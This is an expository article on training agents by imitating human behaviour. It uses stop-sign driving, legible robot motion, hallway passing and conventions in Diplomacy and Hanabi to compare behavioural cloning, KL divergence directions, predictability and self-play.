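# Imitating Human Behaviour in AI Agents: Predictability and the Copying of Human Flaws

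## What does it mean for an agent to imitate people?

Imitating people is one of the main ways to build an artificial agent, meaning a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Engineers record what people do at some task, such as driving or office work, and train a network to do the same, so they don't have to define good behaviour themselves. Imitation may also make the agent easier to predict, since the people who share a road or an office with it are used to anticipating other people. But people make mistakes, often the same ones, and break some rules out of habit, and the recordings include this behaviour too.

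A car that arrives at an empty four-way stop, an intersection with a stop sign on every approach, must by law stop completely (New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, 2022), but most drivers don't. In *Behavior at Stop Sign Intersections*, researchers watched 2,390 vehicles at four-way stops and other intersections in two towns in the northeastern United States in 1998, and about 15% stopped completely. For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, reporters filmed more than 2,300 vehicles. Roughly 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% made a rolling stop and 5.5% didn't stop at all. A driver who has followed other cars through such intersections for years will expect the car ahead to slow down and roll through, and may brake late if it stops completely.

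*Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that automated vehicles will need to adapt to human driving and mimic it, using stop signs as its example. But the vehicle code requires a full stop, even when human drivers don't make one. To decide what a car trained on recordings of people should do at a stop sign, it helps to know what the car learns from those recordings, which can be described fairly precisely.

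### Learning from recordings, and learning without them

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a trained network, and it usually assigns a probability to each available action. If the car can only make a full stop or roll through the empty stop sign, its policy there can be described by a single number, the probability of a full stop.

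Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, follow the field in calling whoever supplies the recordings "the expert", and they point out that the learner is not, in general, supposed to do better than the expert. The simplest form is behavioural cloning. For each recorded moment the network receives what the demonstrator observed and has to predict what the demonstrator did. Training then adjusts the network so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as a sum of log-probabilities,

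Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ the action the demonstrator took in it, and π the probability that the policy gives to that action.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 arrivals at empty stop signs, with 15 full stops and 85 rolls. A policy that stops with probability q scores 15 ln q + 85 ln(1 − q). The derivative is zero at q = 0.15, so the best possible clone stops fully 15 times in 100, as the drivers did. The network learns this proportion from the whole collection, since each recording shows only what one driver did on one occasion. The score has no term for the law or for what the sign is meant to prevent. Behavioural cloning treats the expert's actions as optimal, but as Santana notes, real demonstrators hesitate and overshoot their turns, so even a perfect copy of them can perform poorly.

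Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of human behaviour. The agent tries things out, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. In self-play, the agent practises with copies of itself, so its partners get better as it does. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as a way around the hard problem of modelling the other players.

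A car trained by pure self-play can still develop at least one human habit, the rolling stop. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, rewarding progress and penalising collisions and running red lights. They did not penalise crossing a stop line, because their map does not separate stop signs from the much more common yield signs. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations on a standard set of test routes. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A driver rewarded for progress and not penalised for rolling will learn the rolling stop by itself, so a car that rolls has not necessarily copied anyone.

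### Two ways of measuring the distance from human behaviour

An agent's human-likeness is how closely its behaviour matches the distribution of human behaviour in the same situations. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)].

The order matters because the formula averages over what people do when people are P and the policy is Q, but over what the policy does when the two are swapped. The table compares several policies with drivers who stop fully 15% of the time and otherwise roll.

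| How often the policy stops fully | KL(human ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| never | infinite | 0.16 |
| always | infinite | 1.90 |

As full stops get rarer, the middle column grows without limit while the right-hand column levels off. The general reason, given in *TMPO* (2026), is that an action people sometimes take but the policy never takes adds an infinite term to the first sum and nothing to the second.

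Now suppose a lorry is crossing the intersection and every recorded driver brakes for it. A policy brakes nine times in ten and otherwise drives on. KL(human ‖ policy) is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, which is lower than the value for stopping too seldom at an empty intersection in any row of the table. KL(policy ‖ human) is infinite, because nobody in the recordings drove on. The first direction therefore penalizes a policy for leaving out behaviour that people sometimes show, while the second penalizes it for actions that no one took. Anyone who wants a car to be "close to human" has to decide which of these they mean.

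Behavioural cloning trains a policy to maximise the log-probability of the recorded human actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that this is the same as minimising KL(human ‖ policy), apart from a constant that the policy cannot affect. Some other imitation methods minimise the reverse, KL(policy ‖ human). Cornelisse and colleagues also put the human distribution first, but they use the divergence as a penalty in self-play. They clone a policy from a small amount of human driving, then use the penalty to pull the self-play policy toward it. They compute the penalty in the situations the self-play car reaches rather than those in the recordings.

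If a network could match people exactly, the direction of the KL divergence would not affect the end result, since both divergences are zero at a perfect match. The direction matters when the network can't match them exactly, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes. For example, half of drivers might steer left around a fallen branch and half right, while the network can represent only one preferred steering angle with some spread around it. Minimising KL(human ‖ policy) centres the spread on the branch and stretches it over both options, whereas minimising KL(policy ‖ human) settles on one side. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes cloned policies blending options in this way and argues for the reverse direction for that reason. How much the direction matters in practice is less certain. Ghasemipour and colleagues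 suspected that it explained why newer methods beat cloning when demonstrations are few, but in their experiments most of the advantage came from another feature of those methods, which match the situations the expert gets into as well as the expert's actions.

In the last row of the table, a car that obeys the law at every empty stop sign is infinitely far from human behaviour by one measure. By the other, it is more than ten times as far from human behaviour as a car that never stops fully. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that the people were wrong.

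### What a record of human behaviour contains

Recorded driving is better divided into five kinds of behaviour than into good driving to copy and bad driving to leave out. Some of what people do is useful only because others expect it, and some of what they expect is against the rules.

| Kind | What it is | On the road | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary convention | One of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others do | Keeping to the right | Writing the day before the month in dates |
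| Signal of intent | Behaviour from which others can tell what someone is about to do | Edging forward to take one's turn at an intersection | Typing a heading into a shared document to claim that part |
| Slip | A mistake that varies from person to person and from time to time | Switching on the wipers instead of the indicator | Sending an email without its attachment |
| Shared bias | A mistake that most people make in the same direction | Underestimating one's speed just after leaving a motorway | Underestimating how long a report will take |
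| Customary violation | A breach of a formal rule that most people commit and expect of others | Rolling through an empty stop | Approving expense claims without reading the receipts |

Psychologists have long separated violations from errors. *Errors and Violations on the Roads* reports a questionnaire in which 520 drivers judged how often they committed various errors and violations while driving. Violations fell with age but errors did not, and men of all ages reported more violations than women. The paper concludes that errors come from the way people process information, while violations need a social or motivational explanation. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, distinguished errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself, and used the word "slip" only for some of the first kind.

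An agent that imitates people calls for a slightly different classification of errors. Because it learns from the whole collection of examples, whether other drivers misjudge gaps in the same direction matters more than why one driver did. The table therefore uses "slip" in a wider sense, which includes a bad plan if it is specific to one person on one occasion.

Real recordings are hard to sort into these kinds because they show what people did but not why. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest studied drivers at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s. When there was cross traffic, 78% of drivers stopped fully, compared with 15% when there was none. Feest excluded the cars that had waited for cross traffic from the main analysis because nobody could tell whether the sign or the traffic had stopped them. A cloned policy learns from the same kind of ambiguous evidence.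 Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reasons by inferring which reward function would explain the expert's actions, but it starts from the same recordings.

### Convention, norm and law

The stop sign also shows why "the rules of the road" is an ambiguous phrase. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises, driving on a particular side of the road is a convention, and people may conform to it simply because they expect others to, even if nobody disapproves of those who don't. Two groups of drivers can therefore have different conventions that work equally well until the groups meet. Sisask and colleagues' self-play cars are an example. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, the cars never collided, but in 59% of them the car on the main road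 gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter. The cars had a workable way of settling who goes first, but it would have baffled a human driver on the main road.

A norm is a standard that people hold one another to. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe norms as informal rules about what is appropriate or forbidden, which sometimes also appear in formal law but do not depend on it. A law is a written rule backed by official penalties. Common behaviour, norms and law can coincide, as they do for which side of the road to drive on, but they differ at an empty stop sign. Feest contrasted the announced regulation with what one might call the "living law", which arguably permits the rolling stop that 62% of drivers in the full sample made. The police seem to have tolerated rolling stops, since only 617 of the 22,158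 citations for moving violations in Berkeley in 1966 were for stop signs. The written rule still had some social force, since 21% of drivers with a passenger stopped fully, compared with 10% of those who were alone.

The question about the car at the empty intersection combines two questions. Which of the five kinds of behaviour does an observer rely on, and which does the training method copy? The driver behind relies on the convention about sides and on signals such as the car's edging forward, but gains nothing from the car's slips. Shared biases are less clear, since an experienced driver may well allow for them. The driver behind also relies on the customary violation, the rolling stop, so a lawful stop can come as a surprise. Behavioural cloning does not distinguish between these kinds of behaviour. It raises the probability of an action according to how often people took it in a given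 situation. Pure self-play copies nothing from people, yet it can learn the rolling stop while missing the convention about who goes first.

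## Is acting like a human the same as being predictable?

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible when an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A driver following a car toward a stop sign usually knows where the car is going and needs to anticipate how it will get there, so predictable motion helps. A pedestrian waiting to cross can see how the car is moving and has to work out whether it is about to stop, so legible motion helps.

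Predictable motion need not be legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) explain why in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, using handwriting as an example. People write their diaries in an everyday scrawl, as their friends would expect, but they write more carefully when a stranger has to read the result.

Neither definition includes how people move. Human-like motion is predictable only if the observer expects it from this agent, and it is legible only if the agent's other possible goals would have produced motion that looks different.

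### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement. They give every path a number C, which is lower for more efficient paths. In their examples, C is the squared speed added up over the movement, so a straight reach has the lowest C. A path's predictability score is exp(−C), which falls exponentially as C rises, so the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C.

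An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards, from the path to the goal. Using Bayes' rule, Dragan and Srinivasa arrive at

P(G | path so far) ∝ [exp(−cost so far − cheapest remaining cost to G) / exp(−cheapest total cost to G)] · P(G),

where P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before anything moved. The fraction compares the cheapest way of reaching G through the current position with the cheapest way of reaching it at all. If the motion so far would have been a detour on the way to G, then G becomes less likely. (An exact calculation would add up all possible paths to each goal. The formula approximates each sum by its cheapest path.)

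Suppose a robot arm is reaching for bottle A, which stands close to bottle B. An observer thinks the two bottles are equally likely to be the target, and the easiest path to either takes 10 units of effort. The table shows three ways the reach might begin.

| Start of the reach | Cost so far | Cheapest remaining cost to A | Cheapest remaining cost to B | Total cost of reaching A | Observer's confidence in A |
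|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 60% |
| Exaggerated, bending away from B | 4 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 82% |
| Enormous detour | 20 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 99.8% |

For the direct start, the fraction is exp(−4 − 6.0 + 10) = 1 for A and exp(−4 − 6.4 + 10) ≈ 0.67 for B, so the observer's confidence in A is 1/1.67, or about 60%. For the exaggerated start, the two values are about 0.61 and 0.14, which raises that confidence to 82%. The bend therefore makes the motion more legible, but it also makes it less predictable, because it adds 0.5 to the path's cost and so lowers the predictability score to 61% of the direct path's.

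To score a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the observer's confidence in the true goal G* over the duration T, giving more weight to early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t.

With this choice of f, the first half of the movement counts for three quarters of the score. A planner can start from the direct path and adjust it step by step to raise the score. This produces exaggeration without anyone programming it, but only where it helps. When the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, the direct path is already the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest that it was reaching for a neighbouring object.

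The last row of the table shows a flaw in the model. The cost so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels out. However far the arm has strayed, the model's observer only compares A with B and never considers that the robot might be broken. A planner that maximises the legibility score can therefore produce increasingly strange paths. Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by capping the path's total cost at β.

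### What happened when people watched

To test whether the two qualities conflict in practice, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a human or a two-armed robot named HERB reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Each reach followed either a direct or an exaggerated path. They cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes.

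Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and got a score that rewarded fast, correct answers. They averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated path and 5.73 for the direct one, while random answers would have averaged 2.5. So matching people's expectations did conflict with making the goal clear quickly, but both effects were small. The choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in each measure.

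Exaggeration also helped less when the human did it than when the dot or HERB did. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them less sure of the goal. If so, a machine can exaggerate more than a person can to make its goal clear.

Their other experiment tested the limit β with the dot and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose as they allowed more exaggeration, up to β = 40, and then levelled off, although they had expected it to fall again at high values. But many viewers of the most extreme path had answered almost immediately, so their responses gave little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half before answering. These viewers were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than with either the direct path or the most extreme one.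 Those who saw the most extreme path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object.

It is less clear that the formula can rank arbitrary movements. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten legibility scores, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, with the guesses of 640 people who watched parts of a robot arm's reach toward one of three objects. The correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size, and several had the wrong sign. The score that did best used people's guesses as an input. In a further test with 102 people, the viewing angle, which most of the scores ignore, changed how easily people could read the same movement. These findings are a reason for caution about results that rest on scores alone. For example, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion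 Models*, can adjust a simulated arm's motion smoothly from ambiguous to highly legible, but they have not yet tested it on human observers.

### Does clearer motion help people do anything?

In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) studied people working with a robot on a physical task, which is harder than watching a video. She found that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort.

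More recent studies have measured larger effects in settings where ambiguity causes problems. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which a person steers with a controller while software infers the target and helps. If the help follows the direct path, the person can't tell whether the software has inferred the right target, and has to keep steering. In the experiment, 20 people steered a simulated agent toward one of two adjacent targets, and each trial was paused halfway. With direct assistance, participants could name the target the software had inferred in 54% of trials, close to the 50% expected by chance. With moderately exaggerated assistance they could do so in 96%, and with strongly exaggerated assistance in 99%.

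More exaggeration was not always better, though. Participants rated the collaboration about equally good at the moderate and strong settings, and some found the strong one too assertive. With a real robot arm and 15 people, legible assistance cut users' steering effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer (about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software is confident and wrong, but they warn that users might find the mistaken help harder to ignore.

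Knowing a robot's target doesn't always tell the person watching whether the robot will succeed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm onto the right course when they thought it was about to fail. Whether the arm moved legibly, directly or misleadingly had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted its success. With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A simpler explanation is that half of the planned failures ended near the correct hole rather than in a wrong one, and a clear movement toward a spot beside the hole looks much like a clear movement toward the hole.

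The robot's record did affect how people corrected it. People overlooked 11% of the necessary corrections when the robot usually failed, but only 3% when it usually succeeded. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the successful robot, 10% compared with 2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

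When two people meet in a hallway, each can usually see where the other is going but still needs to know on which side the other will pass. A robot that predicts this badly may surprise a pedestrian, who then does something else the robot didn't predict, and the two sidestep back and forth. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) call this the "reciprocal dance" in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*.

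Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested what a robot should make clear in this situation. In a hallway two metres wide, 45 people walked back and forth to put stickers on boards at the two ends while a robot repeatedly came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot's controller. One made the robot's destination clear, one made a randomly chosen passing side clear, and two made clear a passing side that they adapted to the person's movements. The fifth only avoided collisions. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and how competent people thought the robot was.

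| What the motion made clear | Comfortable gap settled, in seconds before closest approach | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted by reinforcing the side that was emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted by choosing the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.05 |
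| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Making the agent's destination legible was no better than making nothing legible. In a hallway, the direct path to one end could hardly be mistaken for a path to the other, so it already makes the destination as legible as it can be. But it does not show a pedestrian which side the agent will pass on. The legibility formula still works here, but only if its list of possible goals includes the alternatives the observer cares about.

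Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the robots did well simply by following the usual side convention. People and robots settled on the same side in 69% of all encounters. The random-side robot kept to the usual side only about half the time, compared with 76% for the robot that signalled nothing, yet it settled encounters much earlier. A clear signal can therefore make up for an unconventional choice of side. The adaptive robots' results are harder to interpret because these robots also did more of the avoiding, and people may have liked them for that.

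All this might matter less to someone looking at a phone. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by a number λ, and divide the costs by it before computing the observer's confidence. In the example with the two bottles, λ = 3 would reduce the observer's confidence from 82% to 62% after an exaggerated start, and from 60% to 53% after a direct one. The researchers then had another 45 people walk the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone.

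The distracted participants walked more slowly and no longer rated the controllers differently, but their movements still differed between controllers. With the two adaptive robots, the comfortable gap was in place 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. Goyal and colleagues found no evidence that distraction changed the size of the benefit on any measure. This supports neither their prediction that legible motion would help distracted people more nor the formula, which suggests that it should help them less. The difference may not have shown because a single slow robot in a narrow hallway is hard to overlook.

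### Do people expect a robot to move like a person?

In Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, the direct path was more predictable than the exaggerated one for the dot and, by their account, for the human, but not for the robot, HERB. When they asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, they got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move one joint at a time because it wasn't flexible enough for a natural reach. A fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would brace itself against the other object.

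Five people can't establish what the public expects of robots, but they show that people don't automatically expect the same things of a two-armed robot as they do of one another. These five based their expectations on what they thought the machine could do. Expectations can also change with experience. Dragan and Srinivasa mention early results in which people got better at anticipating a robot's movements after seeing more of them, though the improvement was limited, especially for less natural motion. This gives some support to human-like motion, which people may find easier to learn.

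Speed offers a more direct test, because engineers can change how fast a robot moves at each moment and leave its path alone. According to the minimum-jerk model, which *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) describes, a human arm moves between two points so as to minimise the total squared jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. For a movement that starts and ends at rest, the fraction of the distance covered after a fraction s of the time is

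10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵.

The hand speeds up smoothly, reaches almost twice its average speed halfway through the movement, and slows down again. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) cites earlier research in which people reacted faster to a robot handing them something when it moved this way.

*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) reports mixed results from a newer experiment, in which people used a hand-held grabber to take a peg from a moving robot arm. Minimum-jerk motion, which has human-like timing, led to more successful pickups than constant acceleration, and people started moving earlier. But they also started earlier when the arm moved at a constant speed, which is very mechanical, and their paths to the peg were straightest in that condition. When dropping off the peg, they reacted later after minimum-jerk motion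 than after any of the other motions tested. Human-like timing therefore helps with some parts of a handover, but constant speed can do as well or better in others. Human-like timing also doesn't resolve an ambiguous goal, because the minimum-jerk path is a straight line, and a straight line toward one of two neighbouring bottles is the direct start from the example above.

Ordinary human behaviour can be hard to predict, even for other people. Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018), in *Action Anticipation*, filmed an actor who picked up a ball and either placed it on a table or gave it to someone. They showed the clips to 55 people. When a clip ended just after the actor's eyes had moved toward the target, viewers recognised placing 85% of the time but recognised giving less often than chance, partly because they tended to assume placing before seeing any cue. The actor was also inconsistent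 when giving the ball, sometimes looking at the receiver's hand, sometimes at the face, and sometimes from one to the other.

Duarte and colleagues then programmed a humanoid robot, iCub, with arm movements modelled on the actor's and a rough copy of the actor's gaze. Another 20 people watched the robot and had a much easier time than the first group had with the human. Copying the human's gaze clearly helped, since the success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when the researchers blurred the robot's whole head. But being humanlike can't explain why the robot did better than an actual human. Duarte and colleagues think the difference may come from iCub's black eyes, which stand out against its white face and make a shift of gaze easy to see.

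### A perfect imitator is not perfectly predictable

Researchers who want to measure predictability need some estimate of what observers expect, and human behaviour is a convenient source. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose collecting movements that people would choose or endorse for a given goal, fitting a probability distribution p to them, and scoring the robot's movement by its average log-probability per step,

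(1/N) ln p(robot's path | goal, situation).

This is behavioural cloning's score with the roles exchanged: it asks how probable people's behaviour makes the robot's actions, not the reverse.

Acting like a human and being predictable differ at an empty stop sign. Suppose observers expect 15% of cars to stop fully and 85% to roll through, and a car's predictability is the log of the probability they gave to what it did. A car that always rolls scores ln 0.85, or −0.16, while a perfect clone of human drivers averages −0.42. The clone copies drivers' inconsistency too, so a driver behind it who expects it to roll will be wrong about one time in seven. To be as predictable as possible, a car should always do what most drivers do, although no population of drivers is that consistent.

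A car that always stops fully scores −1.90, by far the worst of the three. Yet someone who has followed that car to work for a week would predict every stop. The score changes completely depending on whether p describes drivers in general or this car. Early on, when few people have met such a car, they probably expect it to behave more like drivers in general. Pagliarani and colleagues treat their estimate as a stand-in that researchers should check against people's reports of surprise and their success in anticipating the robot.

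### Signals that no human body can make

Machines can communicate without moving. Cars have long had brake lights and indicators, and some automated cars carry lights or displays meant for pedestrians. These signals don't imitate anything a person does with their body, and they can clear up an ambiguity without requiring a detour.

The same arithmetic shows how much such a signal helps. Suppose the robot arm has a light that is on 95% of the time when it is reaching for A and 5% of the time when it is reaching for B. An observer who knows this can multiply the odds in favour of A by 19 when the light is on. The direct start alone gave the observer 60% confidence in A, and the light raises this to about 97% while the arm still takes the most efficient path. However, the light doesn't help an observer who has never learned what it means, whereas anyone who assumes that the arm moves with some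 purpose can read exaggerated motion at first sight.

Lights and displays also compete for attention. Liu and colleagues chose to communicate through motion partly because a separate display needs extra hardware and makes users divide their attention between steering and watching the display. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to communicate mainly through motion, with lights, sounds and displays resolving any remaining ambiguity. To communicate what robots can and can't do, they recommend signals standardised like traffic signals, so that people don't have to learn new ones for each machine.

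Even a signal that everyone understands only distinguishes the possibilities it was designed to distinguish. At a stop sign, a driver can see from the brake lights of the car ahead that it is slowing down, but not whether it will stop fully or roll through, because the lights come on in both cases.

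## When do people and agents need to share a convention?

Two drivers who meet on a narrow, unmarked road must each pick a side. They can pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Game theorists call this a coordination game because the players do well by matching their choices and can match in more than one way. Each way of matching is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

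In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis treated conventions as solutions to recurring coordination games. People would switch to another solution if they expected everyone else to. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) applies the idea to artificial agents. An agent that joins an existing group has to end up in the equilibrium the group has already settled on.

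### The passing game

Suppose the two drivers score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. An agent that practises with copies of itself starts with no preference. Eventually the copies choose one side slightly more often by chance. That side then becomes slightly more rewarding, and training amplifies the difference until they all always choose it. The score favours neither side, so about half of training runs end on the left and half on the right.

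If people keep right, an agent trained this way has an even chance of learning to keep left. Each training run settles on one side, so an agent that learns to keep left will clash with people in every encounter. Its perfect training score doesn't reveal the problem.

Now suppose the human convention, keeping right, is the worse one. Two drivers each score 0.8 if both keep right and 1 if both keep left. Against a partner who still chooses at random, keeping left earns 0.5 on average and keeping right earns 0.4, so self-play will now usually end on the left. An agent that learns to keep left has found the better convention, but it will clash with people who keep right.

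Whether it should copy people depends on how many of its partners follow the human convention. If that share is p, keeping right earns 0.8p and keeping left earns 1 − p. Copying pays when

0.8p > 1 − p, or p > 1/1.8 ≈ 56%.

If a clash loses c points instead of scoring zero, the threshold becomes (1 + c)/(1.8 + 2c). This is about 51% when c = 5, and it approaches 50% as c grows. When a clash means a crash, it hardly matters which convention is better, and the agent should do what most others do. But the agents' own choices also affect what most cars do. Once more than 44% of the cars on the road keep left, an agent does better by keeping left too under the original scoring, where a clash scores zero.

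### Strong players that don't fit in

Self-play produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where this problem doesn't arise. In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, and a human mistake only helps the machine. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that in a cooperative game the same mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent didn't expect it.

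The board game Diplomacy shows both cases. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and need temporary allies, since one player's attack often succeeds only if another player orders support for that exact attack. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to guess which attack an ally is planning.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human data. In a two-player variant, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA played against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. DORA got 11.0% of the score, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs got only 1.1%.

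DORA also did poorly among agents trained the same way. When the researchers ran the training twice and put one agent from one run among six from the other, the lone agent scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from. They also trained an agent first on human games and then through self-play. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Self-play made this agent much stronger, but its starting point seems to have determined which agents it played well among.

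These opponents in the seven-player game were programs, not people, so they provide only indirect evidence about human conventions. Skill can also make up for some of the mismatch. A lone DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program based on human data. Researchers still acted on this evidence. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes self-play that starts from an imitation of human players and stays anchored to it, and Cornelisse and colleagues use a human anchor in driving.

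### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by playing the cards in the right order, and can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Because hints are scarce, experienced partners give them extra meanings.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. Each had developed its own code for hints. One agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a request to play the second.

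Hu and colleagues proposed a variation called other-play, which makes such codes useless during training. It maximises

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the score that two policies achieve together and φ is a random relabelling that makes no difference to the game. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so the training program shuffles their names separately for each player. A private rule like "blue means discard" then fails, because the partner sees a different colour. Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. For a version of the method with an extra training task, it rose from 17.65 to 22.07.

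The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of those games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. (Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing, while the usual rules give them zero.) This self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents whose training had differed only in its random seed, so playing well with them did not guarantee that it would play well with people.

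Other-play can't solve every coordination problem. In the passing game with equal payoffs, relabelling left and right gives the agent no basis for choosing a side, and no policy has an expected payoff above 0.5. When the human convention has a payoff of 0.8 and the alternative has a payoff of 1, the sides are no longer interchangeable, so other-play chooses the better side and fails to coordinate with people. It searches for a solution that a partner could reach by the same reasoning, but people may have settled on their convention through history.

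People can also coordinate on focal points, options that stand out because of a shared background. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to its best-known landmark. According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), if different options stand out to language models than to people, the two may fail to coordinate when communication is limited.

### A few observations can settle which convention to follow

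An agent may need very little human data to find the right equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten simulated drivers to reach goals on a grid without colliding. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and a driver who moved to a group with the other convention earned less. The researchers then gave each agent a few recorded actions from the group it was going to join, and trained it by self-play to maximise

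reward + λ Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The sum is the score from behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. Twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to guide the agents to the correct side of the road for their group. A policy cloned from the same recordings drove badly. Twenty actions are too few to learn driving from, but the agents learn that from the reward and need the recordings only to choose a side.

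The passing game shows why this works. If the copies begin by keeping right more than 56% of the time, keeping right is the best reply even when its reward is only 0.8, and self-play will stay there. The recordings only have to push training past that point. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a more general result for games in which a convention becomes more attractive the more closely others follow it. When learning begins with the observed actions, it reaches the observed convention from every starting point that would have led there without them, and from some that would not have.

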